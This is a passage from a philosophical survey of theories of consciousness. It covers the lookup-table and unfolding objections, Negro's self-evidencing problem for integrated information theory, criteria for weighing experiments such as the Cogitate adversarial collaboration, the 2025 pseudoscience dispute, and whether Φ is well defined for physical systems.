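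Adding and subtracting n is not much of a problem for functionalists, who can say that this redundant step makes no difference to the mind. Another of Block's examples, a robot called "Blockhead", is a more serious problem. It looks up its replies in an enormous table and so answers every question as a person would. It does no reasoning, and functionalists have generally accepted that it lacks the intelligence of the person it imitates.

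Kleiner had already raised this problem for global workspace theory, since a lookup table could reproduce the behaviour of a system with a workspace. Herzog and colleagues answered in 2022 that if one defines the workspace functionally, "the lookup table also realizes a global workspace". They added that no theorem shows that the same input-output function can arise both with and without a workspace, and cited Ganesh's *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020), a reply to Kleiner and Hoel. They conceded that Kleiner's argument works against any theory that identifies consciousness with one particular non-functional process.

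Usher and colleagues ask in what sense the table and the workspace are functionally the same. A functionalist can treat them alike if they are two physical ways of running one algorithm. But they seem to be different algorithms, in which case they share only outward behaviour. Anyone who says that this is enough for consciousness accepts a version of behaviourism.

The rejoinder looks right, because a workspace makes information available to many other processes, and a table that goes straight from question to reply has no such processes. The missing theorem does not help either, since one can write down the table for any experiment with a finite number of possible inputs. The argument therefore depends on whether the table counts as a workspace. Herzog and colleagues would have to say what a system without a workspace would look like if it behaved in the same way.

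Usher and colleagues are less convincing when they appeal to ordinary cognitive science, where researchers can work out which algorithm people use. They do so with evidence beyond inputs and outputs, including brain recordings. P4 allows such recordings, but not as signs of consciousness from the outset. Finding out which algorithm a system runs does not show how to find out whether that algorithm comes with experience.

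### Testing recurrence in people

Usher and colleagues instead propose using phenomenological, behavioural and neural evidence together. They borrow a comparison from Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea. Doctors first knew hepatitis as a cluster of symptoms such as fever and jaundice, then found the viruses behind some cases. Researchers could likewise start from a cluster of signs of consciousness and look for the mechanism that explains why those signs occur together.

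They sketch one experiment to show that this need not be circular. Experimenters could use magnetic stimulation, drugs or optogenetics (controlling neurons with light) to briefly stimulate or disrupt recurrent processing in a chosen brain area. They would try it on themselves and notice whether their experience changes, or try it on volunteers and ask them. They would trust a volunteer's report only if it met the paper's three conditions, which include having a brain relevantly like our own. The result could raise or lower confidence that human consciousness needs recurrence, and interpreting it doesn't require assuming that recurrence matters.

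Requiring a similar brain could bring back the circularity. Suppose a volunteer whose feedback has been cut off still reports seeing the picture. A supporter of recurrence might dismiss the report by arguing that this brain is temporarily no longer like ours. To prevent this, the experimenters would have to agree beforehand that such a report counts against the hypothesis.

The paper anticipates a different objection from functionalists, that disrupting feedback also disrupts whatever function the feedback served, so a loss of experience would fit both theories. They would have the experimenters replace the recurrent circuit with a feedforward one that does the same job. Usher and colleagues reply by discussing a complete feedforward robot, which cannot be tested this way because it has no recurrent connections to disrupt. They say the robot might be conscious, but that this would not change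 what the experiment shows about humans. However, the objection also applies to a person with a feedforward implant, and their reply does not answer it in that case.

Usher and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should, for now, build and test theories of consciousness on humans, because we may be unable to tell whether systems unlike us are conscious. They draw on Block's example of Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, who is organised much as we are but made of different material. Data's behaviour gives us a reason to think he is conscious, but Block argues that we have no rational way to decide whether this outweighs the doubt raised by his construction. Usher and colleagues think the feedforward robot leaves us in the same position, even if recurrence turns out to be necessary for consciousness in humans. Under what they call the "humility principle", scientists would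 stay silent about such systems. The more ambitious alternative is to extrapolate from human cases, and perhaps one day to test the extrapolation by implanting structures modelled on the other system into our own brains.

Kleiner and Hoel had objected to a humans-only rule two years earlier. If a theory implies that an octopus feels nothing, the rule would require us to believe the theory even when the octopus behaves as though it is in pain. The humility principle avoids this problem because it recommends no belief about what the octopus feels. But the principle does little to help IIT, which assigns a Φ to every physical system and so has implications about octopuses and robots whether or not anyone can test them.

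Kleiner and Hoel's other objection is harder to avoid. They say that even among humans, internal data may vary while reports stay fixed, particularly once experimenters intervene with magnetic stimulation, the tool that Usher and colleagues recommend. If a pulse changed the recurrent activity in someone's visual cortex but left every report the same, a theory that predicted a change in experience would face the same difficulty with a human subject as with the two robots.

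## Negro's later work and the dispute up to 2026

Two years after defending IIT against the unfolding argument, Negro raised a problem of his own for the theory in *Can the Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness from Consciousness Itself?* (2022). He grants IIT most of what its critics dispute, assuming that science may start from experience, that the axioms list every essential feature of experience, and that people know these features by direct acquaintance. He then asks whether the axioms support IIT's postulates, the physical requirements that lead to Φ, and concludes that there is not enough information to tell.

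### The self-evidencing problem

According to Negro, the only evidence for a postulate is the experience that the postulate is meant to explain. The philosopher Carl Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, and they are common even though they sound circular. For example, a footprint outside your window is your evidence that a burglar is about, and the burglar explains the footprint. The reasoning goes wrong only if somebody doubts that there is a footprint and you answer that there must be one because there is a burglar.

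Negro thinks IIT can avoid that mistake. Tim Bayne has suggested that people with associative agnosia, a disorder of recognition, may not have fully unified experiences. IIT's proponents would be arguing in a circle if they replied that these patients' experience must be unified because their brains are integrated. They can instead appeal to introspection and say that anyone who doubts the axiom has misunderstood it. This reply may not convince Bayne, but it does not rely on the postulate.

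Excluding rival explanations is harder. Someone repairing the roof could also have left the footprint. You prefer the burglar explanation because of things you already knew, such as the local crime rate and the fact that nobody had booked a repair.

IIT's axiom of integration is that every experience is one whole, and the matching postulate is that a system's cause-effect power must be irreducible to that of its parts. Negro's alternative is that a mechanism contributes to consciousness only if the information it generates is broadcast to a global module that binds information from many sources. This might also explain why experience is unified. Preferring irreducibility requires background knowledge that counts against broadcasting, and Negro says that IIT's proponents have not supplied it. He calls this the self-evidencing problem.

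The choice of postulate could change one's conclusion about the two robots. Doerig and colleagues had described a feedforward network that broadcasts information, so someone who accepts the integration axiom and the broadcasting postulate might count the feedforward robot as conscious. In 2020 Negro had argued that an IIT proponent could conclude from experience that this robot is not conscious. His later paper still allows that inference but shows that experience alone does not require it.

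Other critics had objected that the axioms allow several formulas for Φ, or that the postulates do not follow logically from the axioms. The problem Negro raises comes before any formula is written, and he does not ask for a logical deduction. He notes that Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, ask only for a "good enough" explanation, but he replies that this does not help because IIT still needs each axiom to lead to a single postulate.

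Negro's proposed solution is for IIT's proponents to state their background assumptions. One such assumption could be pandispositionalism, the view that all fundamental properties are causal powers. If the physical world consists of such powers, a postulate about causes and effects fits it better than one about broadcasting. But broadcasting might itself be described as a causal power of a larger-scale system, and then IIT's proponents would have to explain why only the fundamental physical level matters. Negro also constructs a rival postulate in causal terms, which pandispositionalism does not exclude. Under this postulate, a mechanism contributes to consciousness if its cause-effect structure fuses the powers of its constituents.

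Tononi and Boly have since set out many of the assumptions behind the postulates. They define physical existence as cause-effect power. They also assume that a real world exists beyond experience, because this explains why the room is still there when you open your eyes again. They measure a system's integration across its weakest cut on the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists", and they select the overlapping system with the most integrated information on the principle that "what exists is what exists the most".

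This is the kind of disclosure Negro asked for, and it does narrow the choice, but it is less clear that it solves the problem. You could know the local crime rate before you saw the footprint, but it is hard to see what independent evidence supports the principle that what exists is what exists the most. The principles also don't obviously rule out fusion. Negro concluded in 2022 that, until the problem is solved, IIT explains consciousness no better than theories that start from experiments.

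### Judging a theory by its record

Negro did not conclude that researchers should stop testing IIT. In *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions*, a 2023 preprint published in 2024, he considers how much a given experiment should count for or against a theory. His main example is an "adversarial collaboration" led by the Cogitate Consortium. Supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory, the brain-based version of the workspace theory, helped design an experiment for which they made different predictions, and neutral researchers ran it.

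| What the experiment tested | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Initial result, as Negro reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | Areas at the back of the brain are enough | The prefrontal cortex is also needed | Favoured IIT |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the experience | Bursts when the image appears and disappears | Favoured IIT |
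| Which areas are connected | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Closer to workspace theory |

Negro rejects the view that such an experiment eliminates the losing theory, even in the careful form that the philosopher Deborah Mayo gives it. Mayo calls a test severe if a hypothesis would very probably pass it if true and very probably fail it if false. The 1919 eclipse expeditions provided a severe test. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arc seconds and Newton's predicted 0.87, and the two expeditions measured about 1.98 and 1.61. The result about the back of the brain was less decisive, because Lamme's recurrent processing theory also predicts it. Negro still thinks the experiment was informative, since failed predictions force theorists to revise their theories or explain what went wrong.

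Negro applies Lakatos's distinction between a theory's core and the auxiliary assumptions around it. IIT's core consists of the axioms, the postulates and the claim that consciousness is integrated information. The current formula for Φ, which has changed several times, is just outside the core. The prediction about the back of the brain is further out, because it also requires the anatomical assumption that neurons there form grids suited to high Φ.

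Negro draws three criteria from this picture. One is that a prediction should count for more than an accommodation, in which theorists fit their theory to a fact they already wanted to explain. The distinction depends on the role the fact played in building the theory, not on when it was discovered. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but Einstein did not build the theory to explain it, so the anomaly counts as a successful prediction.

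By Negro's own criterion, the cerebellum's irrelevance to consciousness supports recurrence more than it supports IIT. IIT's proponents often present this irrelevance as a fact that any theory must explain, so Negro classes it as an accommodation by IIT. It is a novel success for Lamme's theory, because Lamme did not build the theory around it and the cerebellum's wiring is mostly feedforward. In their 2023 paper, Negro and his co-authors had used the cerebellum as a reason to trust the recurrent robot's reports more.

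George Sperling's 1960 experiments give the opposite result. People who briefly saw a grid of letters could name only four or five, but they could name almost all of any row that Sperling cued just after the grid vanished. This suggests they were conscious of more than they could normally report, though some researchers interpret it differently. The finding helped motivate Lamme's theory, whereas IIT explains it even though it wasn't designed to.

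Negro's next criterion is structural relevance, meaning that a prediction matters more the closer it is to the theory's core. If an experiment contradicted IIT's predictions about attention, IIT's supporters could revise a peripheral assumption with little harm to the theory. The same result might badly damage a theory that ties consciousness closely to attention. Negro compares this to the London Underground, where closing Liverpool Street causes far more trouble than closing Cockfosters.

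The remaining criterion is boldness. A bold prediction departs from what most researchers expect and singles out one theory. Negro's example is IIT's prediction that neurons can contribute to experience while inactive, as long as they can still fire. No other neuroscientific theory of consciousness predicts this.

However, it may be very hard to test, for a reason similar to the unfolding argument. According to IIT, disabling neurons that were not going to fire anyway could change a person's experience. But every other neuron would receive the same signals as before, at least for that moment, so the person would give the same report.

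These criteria replace Popper's yes-or-no test with a matter of degree. Untestable implications need not disqualify a theory, but they provide no support for it. IIT's claim about the feedforward robot is close to the theory's core, and functionalists reject it, so a successful test would strongly support IIT, but without one the claim provides no support.

Negro, Corcoran and colleagues, in *The Philosophy of Science of Consciousness Science*, acknowledge that Lakatos does not say exactly when scientists should abandon a programme. They suggest supplementing Lakatos with Bayesian "bets", in which theorists commit in advance to how probable they consider each outcome. Someone who bets on a narrow range of results gains more support if right, and loses more if wrong. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a result E, Bayes's rule can be written as

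P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The method still cannot settle the case of the two robots. IIT and functionalism give the feedforward robot's report the same probability, since both sides agree about its behaviour. The fraction in the first bracket is therefore 1, and the report does not change the odds.

### The charge of pseudoscience

The dispute became much more public after the first Cogitate results. In September 2023 a large group of researchers posted an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They expanded their case in 2025 in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, *Nature Neuroscience*), where they argue that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. The group, IIT-Concerned, includes Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, three of the four researchers who proposed the unfolding argument.

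Their main argument is that Φ cannot be calculated for a person, because this would require considering every component of the brain at every scale of space and time. They accept that studies of brain complexity during sleep and anaesthesia are scientific. But they argue that these studies do not support IIT over other theories, because almost any sensible measure of complexity would distinguish these states from wakefulness.

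Klincewicz and colleagues observe that IIT's supposedly irrefutable first-person axioms have changed over time, and cite Herzog and colleagues' 2022 paper for the charge that the axioms lead to circularity. They do not develop the unfolding argument, but make a similar point about static grids of logic gates, which IIT counts as conscious. They argue that if this consciousness has no observable consequences, attributing it to a grid is like attributing a soul to the grid.

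The argument from Φ proves less than IIT's critics need, because scientists usually test a theory's core indirectly. Negro had already made this point in 2023, when the workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene complained that the Cogitate experiment did not test IIT's mathematics. The experiment's final report, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), found that areas at the back of the brain did not show the sustained synchronisation that IIT's supporters had predicted. (Workspace theory had failures too, including the general absence of the predicted burst of activity when an image disappeared.) It is hard to see how the missing synchronisation could count against IIT if the theory had no testable consequences.

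IIT-Concerned can answer that the failed prediction was not one of IIT's core claims. Negro's criterion of structural relevance partly supports this answer, because a prediction that depends on so much anatomy can neither weaken nor support the core claims much. Some of IIT's promoters have called it well established, and this is a good reason not to, but it is not enough to show that IIT is pseudoscience.

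IIT's defenders replied in the same journal. According to The New York Times (2025), they wrote that the open letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) present the dispute as a clash between two paradigms. They think the dominant one, which explains consciousness by computation and function, is in crisis because IIT starts from consciousness instead. This continues Ellia and colleagues' argument against the "fallacy of misplaced objectivity", their term for the assumption that science can and should account only for objective properties. Negro signed neither article. The reply's 22 authors include Erik Hoel, who had argued jointly with Kleiner that unfolding-style substitutions threaten most theories.

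It may be too early to speak of a paradigm in crisis. Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean a set of beliefs and methods that guides a whole field. Negro and colleagues cite scholars who think consciousness science does not yet have one and resembles the study of light before Newton, when rival schools each emphasised the observations that suited them. They also cite a survey which found that an experiment's methods alone can predict whether it will support a given theory. They suggest that if the field is still this unsettled, it might be premature to ask whether one of its theories is scientific.

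### What Φ means for a real system

In a more sympathetic assessment, *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are concerned that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems, including brains. They do not contest the axioms or the decision to start from them.

Calculating Φ requires the probability of each possible next state given only the present state. This works for the toy networks in IIT's papers, which have no memory beyond their present state, but fails when the next state also depends on what happened earlier. For example, a model might record whether each neuron is firing but not how long ago it last fired, which affects whether it can fire again. The present state in that model does not determine the probabilities. IIT requires a search through every possible way of dividing a system into units, states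 and time steps, and many of these descriptions have this problem. Barrett and Pedro Mediano had proposed assuming that all past histories are equally likely, but the resulting values do not always converge as one includes more of the past.

This complicates both sides' use of the robots. The rule that feedforward networks have zero Φ applies to idealised networks, whereas a robot is a physical object whose matter can be divided in countless ways. Barrett and colleagues also argue that, if IIT is true, tiny conscious systems, which IIT's supporters call "ontological dust", fill all of space. A feedforward robot would then contain some of these systems or be part of a larger one, but their experiences need not resemble the one the robot reports.

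Tononi and Boly are more confident about machines, and maintain that one can already use the postulates to prove that present-day computers would not have our experiences even if they did everything we do. If Barrett and colleagues are right, a proof about an idealised circuit does not automatically apply to a physical chip. Tononi and Boly themselves describe attributing consciousness to others as an inference, to be trusted only as far as evidence from our own case supports the theory.

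Barrett and colleagues object when researchers say they have "approximated" Φ in a brain. One can approximate a rocket's path with Newton's physics because Einstein's gives a more accurate answer to compare it with. Economic output, by contrast, is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, since no formula connects the two. The perturbational complexity index is likewise only a proxy for Φ, so its clinical success does not show that Φ would behave in the same way.

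They are more encouraging about the content of experience. In a grid-like network, IIT matches each connected patch of units to a region of the visual field, because the patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions. For simple networks, one can work this out without calculating Φ. Such explanations might eventually help with Negro's problem, if IIT's postulates account for features of experience that broadcasting or fusion cannot.

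The same work suggests a reply to Aaronson's high-Φ grids. Barrett and colleagues say that an inactive grid would have only an unchanging experience of empty space, however high its Φ, so a high Φ need not mean a rich experience. This weakens the grids as an objection to IIT, but it does not remove the mismatch between what a network reports and what it experiences, which Doerig and colleagues described.

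Barrett and colleagues say that anyone who repaired the mathematics would still have to prove that no other procedure is consistent with the axioms. This is the mathematical counterpart of Negro's demand for a single best postulate. They also doubt that introspection establishes every axiom. They consider exclusion, the claim that an experience has a definite border, a reasonable assumption but not an obvious one. Tononi and Boly defend exclusion by asking us to imagine an experience with more or less in it, which they point out would also be a definite whole. But a critic could accept that and still wonder whether a smaller experience might exist alongside the larger one, the possibility that IIT needs exclusion to rule out.
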